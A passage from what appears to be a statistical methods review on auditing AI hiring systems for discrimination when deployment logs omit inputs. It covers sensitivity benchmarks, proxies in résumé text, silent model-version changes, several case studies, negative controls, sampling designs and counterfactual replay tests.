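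The log alone also doesn't let an auditor repeat a run on identical inputs, because it leaves some inputs out. The auditor needs complete applications from another source, such as a sample of new applicants whose résumés the company agrees to keep, and has to assume that the system's decisions would have varied about as much between repeated runs on the logged applications.

### Systems that never receive the group label

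The pymetrics models score applicants on gameplay alone, so they receive neither a group label nor a name. In systems like these, the direct effect of group is zero by design, whatever the gap between groups in the log.

In the partial R-squared test, a variable that removes the gap is then certain to exist, because the system's own score is one. Suppose the invented company's system received résumés without names or any other direct sign of sex, and advanced everyone who scored above a fixed threshold. Once the auditor knows whether an applicant's score passed the threshold, knowing the applicant's sex doesn't help predict the decision. Whether the score passed explains 100% of the leftover variation in decisions and 0.25% of the leftover variation in sex, the same values as in the extreme scenario.

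Missing inputs can always explain the gap when a system doesn't receive the label, so a company that offers this explanation has said only that its system doesn't receive the label. An auditor who reports that a missing variable would need to be 2.4 times as strong as the certificate is estimating how implausible this explanation is, even though it must be true. The auditor should ask instead whether the inputs responsible for the gap are legitimate factors or proxies.

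Partial R-squared can't distinguish a variable that is a good reason to prefer an applicant from one that isn't. In the earlier calculation, supervisory experience accounted for 3 points of the gap. Suppose the same shares of men and women mention a team sport, and the system gives the same advantage for it. The sport would have the same two partial R-squared values and account for the same 3 points. Only evidence about the job can show that supervisory experience is a reason to prefer an applicant and a team sport is not.

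One way a system can come to rely on proxies is by learning from biased scores. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy that admissions officers had scored. They raised men's scores and lowered women's, then trained models to predict the altered scores from numerical summaries of the application text. The models learned to favor men. When the added advantage for men was largest, almost no women remained among the top-ranked fifth of applicants.

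The models also treated men and women differently when the researchers gave neither group an advantage. Making an application look male lowered its predicted score by an average of 0.64 points on a scale from 4 to 20. The officers' scores did not differ significantly between men and women after adjustment for 396 criteria that the admissions staff considered important. Isley and colleagues suggest that the summaries left out something relevant on which men and women differed, and that the models used signs of sex as a proxy for it. The models themselves may thus have had a missing variable, and an auditor looking only at the deployment log could not tell its effect apart from that of biased training data.

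The situation is different for a language model that reads names or pronouns, because these may affect its decisions directly. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*) changed the names and pronouns in 801 real applications for teaching jobs. The eight models they tested, all available in April 2024, generally rated the same applications moderately higher when the applicant appeared to be a woman. Vohra and Ravikiran (*The Audit Decides the Verdict*, 2026) found almost no effect of names in five current models. In hiring, names typical of Black applicants changed the shortlisting rate by −0.2 percentage points compared with names typical of white applicants (95% interval −0.5 to +0.2).

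These results come from other applications, and the second study used only 12 base résumés for hiring, so they don't establish how the invented company's system uses a name. But they make it quite possible that most of a 4-point gap comes from the rest of the text. For a model that reads names, the answer to the test of missing inputs is uncertain, and tests with altered inputs can help find it.

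### How much text reveals about group

The benchmark covariates in a log are usually structured fields such as years of experience or region. Text can reveal a person's sex far more accurately than these fields, even when it doesn't include a name. Researchers measure this accuracy with the AUC, which is the chance that a model trained to recognize women gives a higher score to a randomly chosen woman than to a randomly chosen man. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect recognition gives 100%.

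In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) studied 709,000 résumés sent to eight U.S. technology firms. Where possible, they paired each man's résumé with that of a woman who had the same degree and field of study, similar skills, and experience within two years of his. They then removed names, hobbies and gendered words such as "waitress". A language model still predicted sex with an AUC of 82%, or 80% among people who had applied for the same job.

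That matching is similar to how an auditor would adjust for logged covariates, so the result indicates how much the rest of the text would add. The table's last column converts each AUC into a rough R-squared, assuming equal numbers of men and women and normally distributed scores with the same spread in each group.

| Material | AUC for sex | Approximate R² with sex |
|---|---|---|
| Master's applications, full text (Isley and colleagues) | 99.6% | 78% |
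| The same, with names, pronouns and similar signs removed | 81.3% | 28% |
| Matched résumés, same job, with names, hobbies and gendered words removed (Parasurama and Sedoc) | 80% | 26% |
| Scores on the 396 admissions criteria (Isley and colleagues) | 61.7% | 4% |

By the same conversion, an AUC of 53% corresponds to the 0.25% that would erase the gap in the extreme scenario, and an AUC of 56% to the certificate's 1%. Together, the six logged covariates in the invented example explain 5% of the variation in sex, so résumés like those in the technology firms would contain several times as much information about sex as the log.

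Much of the information about sex in a résumé is spread thinly across the text. When Parasurama and Sedoc removed the 100 most revealing features, the AUC for predicting sex fell only from 82% to 81%. They had to remove 40,000 to bring it down to 54%. Even if an auditor is right that no single item in a résumé is as closely related to sex as the certificate is, the text as a whole may be much more closely related to sex than the certificate.

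Some text is less revealing. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) studied letters for a medical residency program. After the researchers replaced names and pronouns with female ones, models identified the applicant's sex correctly 63% of the time. The auditor therefore needs an accuracy figure for the kind of document the system read. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues could still predict race as well as sex from the teaching applications after removing names, pronouns and colleges.

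These figures are an upper limit on the group-side strength, because the system may not use the parts of a résumé that reveal sex. The six logged covariates, for example, explain 5% of the variation in sex when weighted to predict sex, but only 0.9% when weighted by their influence on decisions. If the auditor used the full 26% in the extreme scenario, the possible range would run from about −51 to +43 points, almost as wide as if there were no log. High predictability makes the benchmark's premise harder to defend, but it doesn't show how large the bias is.

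### Pooled versions and thresholds

An unlogged input can also be a fact about the system, like the change of threshold described earlier. Suppose the invented company replaced version A of its screener with a stricter version B halfway through the year, and the log doesn't record which version made each decision. Both versions treat men and women alike, but more women applied in the second half. The table gives rates of advancing adjusted for the logged covariates, assuming these are unrelated to the version.

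| | Version A | Version B | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who applied | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Women who applied | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Men who advanced | 55% | 35% | 47% |
| Women who advanced | 55% | 35% | 43% |

Neither version has a gap between men and women, but the year as a whole has one of 4 percentage points. This is because Version A advances people 20 percentage points more often than the other version, and the share of men who applied under it is 20 percentage points higher than the share of women (20 × 0.20 = 4). Which version an applicant faced explains about 6% of the leftover variation in decisions and 4% of the leftover variation in sex. Its association with sex is four times as strong as the certificate's.

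An auditor who considered only what a résumé might contain would not think of this variable. Omitting it can also hide discrimination. If each version had a true gap of 4 points, but 60% of the women and 40% of the men had applied under the lenient version, the two effects would cancel and the log would show no gap.

A company can change the rule without meaning to. Roy and colleagues asked each of their four models for a score from 0 to 100 and, separately, for a yes-or-no recommendation. The score that best separated a model's yeses from its noes was 53 for one model, 56 for another and 73 for the remaining two. A company that kept a passing score of 60 while switching models could therefore become much stricter or more lenient.

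The company may not know that the model changed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may silently put a new version behind the same model name. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* requested "the latest" version of Jev, and its main runs didn't record which version answered. Only a separate check on the same day established the version. All 2,250 requests in that check went to a single version.

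An auditor who knows when the versions changed can adjust for the version in the same way as for a change of threshold. The regression should preferably also include interactions between the version and the covariates, because a new version may weigh experience or test scores differently. If nobody knows the dates, adjusting for the week of application removes most of the bias, provided that both men and women applied in each week.

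### Logs for which the benchmark keeps its force

The benchmark is more informative when the log is nearly complete. Suppose the invented company replaces its résumé reader with a deterministic system that receives an application form, including the applicant's name. The log keeps every field except one, and a flexible model of the logged fields explains 95% of the variation in decisions. If the adjusted gap is still 4 points, se × √df falls from 0.8 to about 0.23, and the robustness value rises from 4.9% to about 16%.

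Even in the extreme scenario, the missing field would need to explain 2.9% of the leftover variation in sex to erase the gap. A yes-or-no characteristic that half of applicants have would need to differ in frequency by about 17 percentage points between men and women, compared with 5 points for the original log. If the missing field is as closely related to sex as the certificate is, at 1%, the gap still lies between 1.7 and 6.3 points in women's disfavor, however much the field affects decisions.

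It also helps that the auditor can name the missing field, because nobody can make the same kind of judgment about "the rest of the résumé". If the field is the distance from the applicant's home to the workplace, people who know the local labor market can discuss how much men and women with the same experience and qualifications differ on it, and a travel survey may provide figures. They can then say whether 2.9% is plausible, or whether the certificate's 1% is a generous allowance.

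## How the benchmark has performed in simulations and real data

Researchers can check a benchmark comparison only if they know how biased the estimate is. They know this in simulations, because they created the missing variable, and occasionally in real data, when an experiment reveals the bias. Otherwise, they can only report how much the conclusion depends on the benchmark. Five studies illustrate these situations using simulated records, software users, prosecutors, COVID-19 patients and loan applicants. None applies the partial R-squared test to the log of a deployed AI system, so an auditor has to judge how far each result is relevant to one.

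### Where the bound fails in a simulation

*Benchmarking the Unobserved* (Popdonchev, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested how often the bound contains the true bias. Each simulated data set has 2,000 records, with a yes-or-no treatment, an outcome and five covariates that are unrelated to one another. The regression omits a confounder that affects both treatment and outcome. Popdonchev set the confounder's coefficient to 50 values, from half to twice that of a covariate, and ran 250 trials at each value. In every trial, the bound was the largest bias that a missing variable as strong as any one of the covariates could cause.

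The bound covered the true bias in nearly every trial when the confounder was weak. Coverage fell below 95% when the confounder's coefficient was about 0.80 times a covariate's, and below 50% at about 0.94 times. When the two coefficients were equal, coverage was about 29%.

The drop is steep because a stronger confounder increases the bias while slightly shrinking the bound. The bound shrinks because the confounder adds to the unexplained variation in treatment and outcome, so each covariate explains a smaller share.

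The 29% is suspicious, though, because the formal bound can fall short only through sampling error when the coefficients are equal. The missing variable is then exactly as strong as the benchmark, so k = 1 is the correct assumption. Popdonchev describes the bound as Cinelli and Hazlett's corrected version, but the formulas in the thesis's appendix use the covariates' raw partial R-squared values. He therefore seems to have tested informal benchmarking, which Cinelli and Hazlett had already found too lenient in their own simulation.

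A second experiment replaced the five covariates' equal coefficients of 0.5 with one of 0.9 and four of 0.1 or 0.2. The confounder was the same as before, but the bound now held until its coefficient reached 0.72, or 1.43 times the original 0.5. The raw values imply a failure at this point, but the formal bound should hold until the confounder's coefficient matches the strongest covariate's 0.9, which is 1.8 times the original.

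The correction thus moves the point of failure from 0.94 to 1.0 in the first experiment and from 1.43 to 1.8 in the second. The bound still depends on which covariates happen to be in the data, so an auditor whose log contains one powerful covariate gets a wider bound, even if that covariate is unrelated to the missing variables.

Popdonchev also simulated confounders whose effects on treatment and outcome were imperfectly aligned, which corresponds to a |ρ| below 1 in the machine-learning version of the method. With |ρ| at 0.6, the bound held until the confounder's worst-case bias reached 1.78 times the benchmark's.

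### Why a biased estimate can look robust

Popdonchev tracked the statistics an analyst would normally report: both versions of the robustness value, the partial R-squared of treatment with outcome, the adjusted estimate, and its t-value. As the confounder grew stronger and the bound began to fail, they all became more reassuring.

This happens because the bias inflates the estimate, and it takes a stronger missing variable to erase a larger estimate. The same effect appears in the invented company's log. When the company found the record of career breaks and added it to the analysis, the gap fell from 6 points to 4 and the robustness value fell from about 6.7% to about 4.5%. For an auditor estimating the direct effect, the 6-point estimate was more biased than the 4-point one, even though it looked more robust.

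A better statistic would not solve the problem, because different missing variables can produce identical logs while causing different amounts of bias. Popdonchev concludes that a warning has to come from outside the regression. One possible source is a negative control, a comparison in which the true effect must be zero, so any gap the regression estimates there reveals confounding.

Coverage recovered as the confounder became more correlated with a logged covariate. When Popdonchev kept the two coefficients equal and raised this correlation to about 0.3, coverage returned to roughly 100%. The regression was already adjusting for part of the confounder through the covariate, which also supplied a larger benchmark.

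Resemblance between the missing variable and an observed covariate may not help in an actual log. In the simulation, the two were positively correlated and affected treatment and outcome in the same direction. But an apprenticeship that substitutes for a certificate is negatively correlated with it, which makes apprenticeship, the missing variable, more strongly related to sex after adjustment.

The simulation also does not test correlated covariates, which Popdonchev calls the most important case it leaves open. The covariates in a hiring log are almost always correlated. The simulated outcome is continuous, whereas most logged decisions are yes or no. The main findings still held when Popdonchev made the treatment continuous or used three confounders instead of one.

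Popdonchev advises analysts to name the covariate they expect the missing variable to resemble, explain why, and report adjusted estimates for several multiples of its strength, such as k = 1, 2, 3 and 5. Analysts who can justify specific strengths from other knowledge may enter those directly instead. With the certificate as the benchmark, the invented company's gap would be −2.3, −0.7, +1.1 and +4.5 points at these multiples, so reporting only the first would hide the change of sign. The match score that the company later recovered was almost five times as strong as the certificate on the decision side, so a multiple of 5 can be realistic.

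Benchmarking would have worked in a simulation that Gaebler and colleagues designed for another purpose. They simulated prosecutors who decide whether to charge people based on race, criminal history and the police report, then left the report out of the data. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect of race in only 1% to 30% of the simulated data sets, depending on the setting. The simulation's parameters imply a bias of about 1.6 to 2.2 percentage points. Criminal history was still in the data, and a missing variable of the same strength could shift the estimate by about 4 points, which is more than the bias.

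The benchmark is adequate here because the simulated prosecutors gave criminal history twice as much weight as they gave the report. A system that reads résumés may well give the unlogged text more weight than any logged field.

### A software release with a known answer

By December 2022, a new Windows feature had been available for some months, but few users had turned it on. Microsoft then ran a two-week experiment that switched the feature on for a random subset of devices. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) used that subset to find the feature's true effects. They then tried to recover those effects from a second group of devices, whose owners had chosen whether to turn it on.

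The second group resembles a log with missing variables. It covers 445,286 devices, 4.5% of which had the feature on. Owners with the feature on used their devices more. The covariates include usage, region, manufacturer and several device characteristics. Young and Dillon first removed devices that were very unlikely to have the feature on given their covariates, which left 304,651. They then used machine-learning models to adjust for the covariates.

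The two outcomes studied were a general measure of device performance and the yes-or-no outcome that the feature was meant to change. Microsoft keeps confidential exactly what they are.

| | General performance | Targeted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| True effect, from the experiment | +0.210 | 43% decline |
| Adjusted estimate, from owners' choices | +0.206 | 54% decline |
| Robustness value, with \|ρ\| = 0.5 | 1.31% | 74.8% |
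| Missing variable as strong as total device usage | Could reverse the effect | Would barely change it |

The test pointed the wrong way for both outcomes. It made the nearly perfect estimate look fragile and the biased estimate look extremely robust.

The robustness value depends on an effect's size relative to the unexplained variation. The feature changed general performance by only about 0.03 standard deviations, so a weak confounder could erase that effect, though none seems to have been present. It changed the targeted outcome by 3.6 standard deviations. A confounder strong enough to erase that effect is hard to imagine, but a much weaker one could exaggerate it.

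The benchmark did no better than the robustness value. For the targeted outcome, a missing variable as strong as total device usage would have moved the estimate by about 1 percentage point, from roughly −53 to −52. The true effect was about −43 according to the experiment, so the actual error was about ten times as large as that shift. Setting |ρ| to 1 instead of 0.5 would only have doubled the shift.

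The covariates' weak predictive power had been a warning. Among devices with the feature, they predicted the targeted outcome barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 54%, and the strongest of them explained about 0.3% of the leftover variation. Young and Dillon considered this too weak for a benchmark, so they used the strength of total device usage for the general outcome instead, where it explained 2.3% of the leftover variation in performance and 1.3% on the treatment side. Even this benchmark was far too weak, and the premise that the data include the strongest drivers failed.

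The result for general performance depended heavily on |ρ|. Total device usage had a |ρ| of about 0.10. A missing variable with that |ρ| and the same strengths would remove only about a quarter of the effect, whereas at the assumed 0.5 it could reverse the effect's sign. But an auditor can't simply use the lower value from a logged covariate, because the missing variable may behave differently.

The test did correctly show that the feature reduced the targeted outcome, and no plausible confounder would have changed that. Young and Dillon therefore recommend testing against values other than zero when the size of an effect matters, such as the smallest effect that would justify a treatment's cost. Similarly, an auditor who found a 12-point gap might be able to rule out a true gap of zero but not one of 4 points, and the difference could affect what the company has to fix or pay.

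The study also supports the earlier advice to model the logged covariates flexibly. Before adjustment, the estimated effect on general performance was 0.552 in the trimmed data. Well-tuned models brought it close to the experimental result, but the worst-fitting ones left it about as biased as before.

The study covers only two outcomes from one release, both concerning people's choices about software, so the tenfold error can't serve as a correction factor for hiring audits. But it shows that a benchmark can fail badly in a large, well-recorded data set analyzed by people who know the method. AI logs are often similar in size and contain the same kind of routinely collected fields.

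### Felony charging and the choice of covariate

The study closest to a discrimination audit concerns human prosecutors. Gaebler and colleagues examined felony arrests from 2013 to 2019 in a large U.S. county. They compared men and women using 34,871 cases, and Black and non-Hispanic white people using 25,918. The records included criminal history, the alleged offenses, time and place, and whether the case involved a weapon, a gang or an elderly victim. The records omitted some information that prosecutors consider, such as forensic evidence.

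Prosecutors charged 51% of the men and 45% of the women. After adjustment, men were 2.5 percentage points more likely to be charged than similar women (95% interval 1.4 to 3.7). Prosecutors charged 51% of Black and 50% of white arrestees. After adjustment, the estimated difference for Black people compared with similar white people was −0.8 points (−1.8 to +0.2).

Gaebler and colleagues plotted the strength of five groups of covariates and drew a line above which a missing variable could change the sign of the estimate.

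| Benchmark | Gender estimate | Race estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal history | Below the line | Below the line |
| Weapon | Below the line | Below the line |
| Alleged offenses | Near the line | Far above it |
| District | Near the line | Far above it |
| Everything except the alleged offenses | Far above it | Far above it |

Analysts could truthfully report different results depending on which covariate they used as the benchmark. A missing variable as strong as weapon use would not reverse either estimate, but one as strong as the alleged offenses might reverse the race estimate.

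The published intervals imply robustness values of about 2.2% for gender and 1.0% for race. The value for race is lower mainly because the estimate is closer to zero. Reversing the sign of a gap this small isn't very informative, because a change from −0.8 to +0.1 points would hardly matter.

To hide a 2-point disadvantage for Black arrestees, a missing variable would have to explain about 3.4% of the variation in both race and charging that the observed covariates leave unexplained. According to Gaebler and colleagues, a missing variable as strong as all the observed covariates except the alleged offenses could imply an effect of more than 13 points. For a change of that size, the missing variable would have to explain roughly 15% of the unexplained variation in both race and charging.

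The points on the plot are raw partial R-squared values, not formal bounds. Gaebler and colleagues fitted the regression with and without each group of covariates and plotted the difference in explanatory power. The formal correction would move every point further from zero, so any group above the line would stay above it. The correction matters most for the strongest group. If everything except the offenses explained 15% of the leftover variation on both sides, the raw values would allow a shift of about 13 points, while the formal bound would allow about 19.

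Gaebler and colleagues conclude that perceived race and gender had limited effects on charging. They say this conclusion rests on subject knowledge and judgment as well as the calculation. Their data support that judgment better than many AI logs would. The model distinguished charged from uncharged cases well, with an AUC of 86%, and the covariates included the offense, which obviously influences charging decisions. Someone who knows the office can consider whether forensic evidence differs by race as much as the offense does.

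A log that omits the résumé text may be missing most of the information the system used. The fairest comparison in the charging study would then be the last row of the table, where neither estimate is robust.

The study also covers only the direct effect. In 1,637 drug-possession cases, prosecutors charged Black and white people at nearly identical rates, but 62% of those charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's residents. Whether that disparity is justified depends on arrests and on the purpose of drug prosecutions, and no benchmark for charging decisions can assess either.

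### COVID-19 treatment and a thin margin

In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) studied whether the chance of receiving Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for high-risk COVID-19 patients, differed by race among patients who would have died without treatment. This resembles an estimate of unjustified disparity, with medical need as the factor that may legitimately affect who gets the drug.

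Nobody can observe whether a treated patient would have died without the drug, so Byun and colleagues estimated each patient's untreated risk from records that predate it. They assumed that this risk stayed the same for similar patients after the drug became available. The records still omit some factors that influenced treatment, such as patients' financial means.

They measured the strength of such missing information with a ratio, γ. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, some would die without the drug and others would survive without it. If γ is 1.1, the chance of treatment in either group can be at most 1.1 times the chance in the other. A γ of 1 means that the records capture every relevant difference.

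With no limit on γ, the data could not reveal any disparity. If γ was at most 1.11, Black patients who needed the drug received it less often than comparable white patients. The difference between Black and Asian patients remained for γ up to about 1.21.

Byun and colleagues chose diabetes as their benchmark because it raises the risk of severe COVID-19. They trained a model to predict treatment and switched the diabetes entry on and off for each patient. The predicted chance of treatment never changed by a factor of more than 1.09. They concluded that a disparity exists unless some unrecorded factor is more influential than diabetes.

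The margin is thin for the comparison with white patients. A ratio of 1 means no influence, and the ratio for diabetes is 0.09 away from 1, while the threshold is 0.11 away. If a missing factor had about 1.2 times the influence of diabetes on treatment, the data could no longer establish the disparity. For the comparison with Asian patients, the factor would need about 2.3 times the influence of diabetes.

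Byun and colleagues report no confidence interval for the 1.09, so sampling error alone might account for the first gap. They also report the benchmark only for diabetes. A condition can matter for survival without being the strongest influence on who gets a prescription, and a covariate with a ratio of 1.15 would have reversed the conclusion for white patients.

A missing variable that changes the chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09 can't raise γ above 1.09, even if it perfectly predicts who would die. The test thus assumes the worst about the variable's relationship with death and limits only its relationship with treatment, much like the extreme scenario in the partial R-squared method.

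The γ scale can't be converted directly into partial R-squared, so 1.09 and 1.11 can't be read as benchmark multiples. The design could suit an AI system that allocates help with housing, because older records would show who became homeless without help. It is harder to use in hiring. Employers want to know how applicants would perform if hired, so the auditor would need records from a period in which the company hired every applicant.

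### Sensitivity results as compliance evidence

Some researchers want companies to produce sensitivity results routinely. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) propose in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* that a company publish a causal graph before deploying a system. The graph would show how a protected characteristic such as sex could influence the decision, and mark each path as allowed or disallowed. The company would attach a signed record to every decision so that nobody could later change the graph or the log unnoticed.

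Their main measure, the Causal Harm Rate, is the share of people whose decision would change if their protected characteristic changed and could affect the decision only through the disallowed paths. They set a limit of 5%. To test for missing variables, they add a hidden yes-or-no confounder to the model and recalculate the rate with the confounder's strength set to 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The company would report all four rates as a sensitivity profile.

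Kareem and Çeliktaş built direct discrimination against women into a test with 10,000 synthetic loan applicants. The rate was 43%, and the lower end of its confidence interval was still about 21%, well above the limit, at a confounder strength of 1.5. In a standard set of 1,000 German credit records, the rate was 20.4% and the lower end never fell below 17.2%.

These profiles are weak evidence for or against compliance, partly because Kareem and Çeliktaş don't compare the hidden confounder with income, credit score or any other observed covariate. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell whether the top of their scale, which runs from 0 to 1.5, is a demanding test or a trivial one. An auditor could check for the same omission in any such report.

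The synthetic discrimination was also very large: the system approved 45.0% of men and 16.3% of women. As with the targeted outcome in the Windows study, an effect this large will stay above zero or a low limit in most tests, so we can learn little from it about a gap of 4 points.

The most serious weakness is that the result depends on the causal graph. When Kareem and Çeliktaş removed the direct path from sex to the decision, the measured rate fell from 43% to 1.2%, and the same discriminatory system passed. The sensitivity profile assumes the graph is correct, so a company that draws it favorably can report a passing result at every confounder strength. Kareem and Çeliktaş recommend having experts verify the graph, and two experts agreed fairly well on theirs.

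The published profiles test only whether a hidden confounder could explain away a finding of harm. If a company reports a low rate, its estimate should also be tested in reverse, by calculating how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to conceal a rate above 5%.

The requirement to commit in advance is worth keeping, and it would also work for partial R-squared benchmarking. The company and the auditor could agree on the benchmark covariates, the multiples and the smallest gap that matters before anyone runs the regression, so that neither could pick a benchmark to suit the result.

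## Replaying decisions and recovering missing inputs

An audit plan agreed in advance can also include evidence that doesn't require guessing how strong a missing variable is. The evidence an auditor can collect depends on their access. Negative controls require only the deployment log. Estimating the bias directly also requires the missing inputs for some of the records, and replay tests require access to the system itself.

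### Negative controls within the log

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for using a negative control (a comparison in which the true effect must be zero) to detect confounding. In an audit of the direct effect, the group signal must not affect the control, and the unlogged inputs that may bias the original estimate must be able to bias the control too.

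Suppose 2,000 of the invented company's 10,000 applications came through a job board that replaces names with initials and removes titles and pronouns. If the system can't tell an applicant's sex from the rest of the résumé, the direct effect among these applicants is zero. An adjusted gap among them would suggest that something else in the text differs between men and women and affects the decision. *The Role of Placebo Samples in Observational Studies* (2022) calls a group like this a placebo sample and gives college graduates as an example from minimum-wage research, since few of them hold minimum-wage jobs.

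The control can also be a different outcome. Suppose a separate program counts how many of ten software skills each résumé mentions. Changing the name can't change the count, so a difference in average count between men and women with the same logged covariates would show that their résumés differ. But it would reveal little about supervisory experience, which may be biasing the estimate.

With 2,000 applications, the standard error of the gap is 0.8/√2,000, or 1.8 percentage points. Even an estimate of zero would have a 95% interval from −3.5 to +3.5 points, so it couldn't rule out a bias of 3 points. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to define in advance what they will treat as a null result.

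Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, argue that these tests can miss confounding and also raise false alarms. Two differences in the text may cancel out in the control but not in the original estimate. A gap may also appear because people who use that job board are unusual, or because the system inferred their sex after all.

The auditor also can't simply subtract the control's result. If the gap is −3 points among applicants with initials and −4.25 among the rest, the difference of −1.25 equals the direct effect only if the text causes the same bias in both sets. That difference also has a standard error of about 2 points. A negative control can therefore show that an estimate of the direct effect may be biased, but it rarely gives a usable correction. It can't show whether an estimate of the unjustified disparity is biased, because a gap among applicants with initials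 may itself be unjustified.

### Recovering inputs for a random sample

Suppose a backup of the company's careers site turns out to contain the original résumés, but retrieving and reading all 10,000 would cost too much. The auditor can estimate the bias from a sample:

1. Draw 4,000 records at random from the log and retrieve their résumés.
2. Have people who don't know the decisions record the missing facts, such as whether the applicant has supervised staff.
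3. Run the original regression on these 4,000 records, then run it again with the new variables.
4. Subtract the second group coefficient from the first. The difference estimates the omitted-variable bias.

Both regressions must use the same records. In a sample of this size, each group coefficient has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the regression without supervisory experience might give −4.9 instead of the full log's −4.0. If adding supervisory experience changes the coefficient to −1.9, the bias is −3.0. Comparing −1.9 with the full log's −4.0 would give −2.1, which mixes the bias with sampling error.

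The two coefficients share most of their sampling error, so their difference is much more precise than either one. For supervisory experience, with the earlier impact of 20 points and imbalance of 15, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points. The auditor can then correct the full log's estimate from −4.0 to −1.0, with a 95% interval of roughly −2.6 to +0.6.

The sample also lets the auditor measure both partial R-squared values. The standard error of each is approximately

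2R(1 − R²) / √n

where R is the square root of the true partial R-squared and n is the number of records. For a true value of 1% and 4,000 records, this is 2 × 0.1 × 0.99 / 63.2 = 0.0031, or about 0.3 percentage points. The auditor would typically get an interval of about 0.4% to 1.6%. That is enough to judge whether the missing variable is roughly as closely related to sex as the certificate is, so k_D becomes a measurement.

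The approximation follows from a formula by Olkin and Finn, which *Comparing the Impact of Road Networks on COVID-19 Severity* uses to compare regression models. It has two weaknesses here. *Asymptotic confidence interval for R2 in multiple linear regression* (Dedecker, Guedj and Taupin, 2024) shows that intervals that assume normally distributed data are unreliable when the data are not normal, as with yes-or-no decisions. The paper offers a version without this assumption and extends it to partial correlations. The large-sample approximation also breaks down when the true value is zero, and the paper recommends testing the coefficients instead. For an audit, the change in the group coefficient is more useful because it is the bias itself.

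Readers have to record what they find in a résumé as variables, and anything they don't record is still missing. They could use a long checklist, like the 396 admissions criteria that Isley and colleagues had language models score, but a long checklist can explain a lot of variation by chance. In a regression on 4,000 records, 400 meaningless variables would explain about 10% of the leftover variation on each side, far more than the 1% the auditor is trying to measure. The auditor can avoid this by estimating the variables' weights on one half of the sample and testing them on the other.

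The readers should record everything except the group signal if the target is the direct effect, but only job-related facts if the target is the unjustified disparity.

### Records that nobody can recover

Statisticians call this a two-phase design. Researchers collect cheap information on everyone and expensive information on a subset (*Two-phase validation sampling via principal components to improve efficiency in multi-model estimation*, 2025). Instead of drawing a simple random sample, an auditor could oversample records from a rare group or from jobs with few applicants, then weight each record by one divided by its chance of selection. *Flexible and Efficient Estimation of Causal Effects with Error-Prone Exposures* (2024) allows selection to depend even on the outcome, if researchers know or can estimate the selection rule.

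Lost files are harder to handle because the auditor didn't choose which ones are missing. *Efficient Estimation of Causal Effects Under Two-Phase Sampling* (2025) requires that selection depend only on information available for everyone, and that every kind of record have some chance of selection. A researcher who draws the sample can guarantee both conditions, but a company's deletion policy may violate them. If the company deleted the résumé of everyone it rejected, every recovered résumé belongs to someone who advanced, and a regression on those résumés can't show what influenced the decision because the outcome is always the same.

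Suppose instead that the auditor requests 4,000 résumés and receives 3,000, and that adding their contents leaves the 4-point gap unchanged. The bias among the missing quarter of applicants would have to be about 16 points (4 / 0.25) to overturn the finding, assuming a similar mix of men and women. If half the files were missing, 8 points would be enough. The auditor should report how many records were unavailable, along with the decisions, sex and logged covariates for those applicants.

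### Replaying decisions with only the group signal changed

A replay test produces both of an applicant's potential decisions, while the log contains only one. The auditor makes two copies of a complete application, one signaling a man and the other a woman, and runs both through the version of the system that made the logged decisions. The average difference between the decisions on the two copies estimates the direct effect.

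No missing variable can confound this comparison, because the copies contain the same supervisory experience, career breaks and writing, whether or not anyone has recorded them. The auditor also needs no regression or group labels, since they supply both signals themselves. That helps when many labels are missing, as in the pymetrics records.

Random variation in the system complicates the reading of the results. Many audits report the flip rate, the share of applications for which the two copies get different decisions. But some decisions change even when nothing in the application does. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of AI agents in medicine, calls the flip rate between identical runs the instability floor and works out how far a real effect raises it:

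expected flip rate = floor + average of δ²

Here δ is the change in an applicant's probability of a yes when the group signal changes, and the floor is the average flip rate when each of the two copies is rerun unchanged. If the floor is 4% and every woman's chance is 4 points lower than it would be with a man's name, the flip rate rises only to 4.16%. If instead 4% of the women always lose a yes and the rest are unaffected, the average effect is the same but the flip rate rises to 8%. A flip rate close to the floor is therefore not evidence that the signal has no effect.

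The signed difference avoids this problem. Random flips in both directions cancel out on average, so the mean difference is 4 points in both cases. With 4,000 applications, its standard error is 0.3 to 0.4 points, less than half that of the estimate from the full log.

Limits on flip rates can also be too generous. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) compared 500 pairs of candidates for each of nine variants. Between 1.6% and 3.2% of candidates moved into or out of the top ten, and all nine variants passed because the limit was 5%. A system that rejected 4% of women and no men because of their names would also pass.

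### Why a replay test can't measure the unjustified disparity

If the system penalizes career breaks, it penalizes both copies of a résumé equally, so comparing them doesn't reveal the penalty. A replay test would also show no difference in a system that never receives the group signal.

The audit of language models by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues shows that this limit matters in practice. When they removed names and pronouns from the teaching applications, the differences in selection rates between groups barely changed. The model still had all the other information that differed between applicants, which may or may not have been relevant to teaching.

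An auditor can extend the replay test by also changing a suspected proxy. If the auditor removes career breaks from every résumé, reruns them all, and the gap between men and women shrinks by 2 points, those 2 points come from how the system treats breaks. Whether that treatment is unjustified still depends on the job.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) applies a similar idea to individual decisions. The method sets a list of protected characteristics and proxies to the values of the advantaged group, scores the person again, and flags the decision if the outcome changes. It needs only two queries per person. Barach tested it on models trained for the purpose, including one that predicted high incomes from U.S. census data. In the census test, about 0.9% of people lost a favorable decision because of the listed factors, and reviewing the 5% of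 cases with the largest score changes found 55% of those people.

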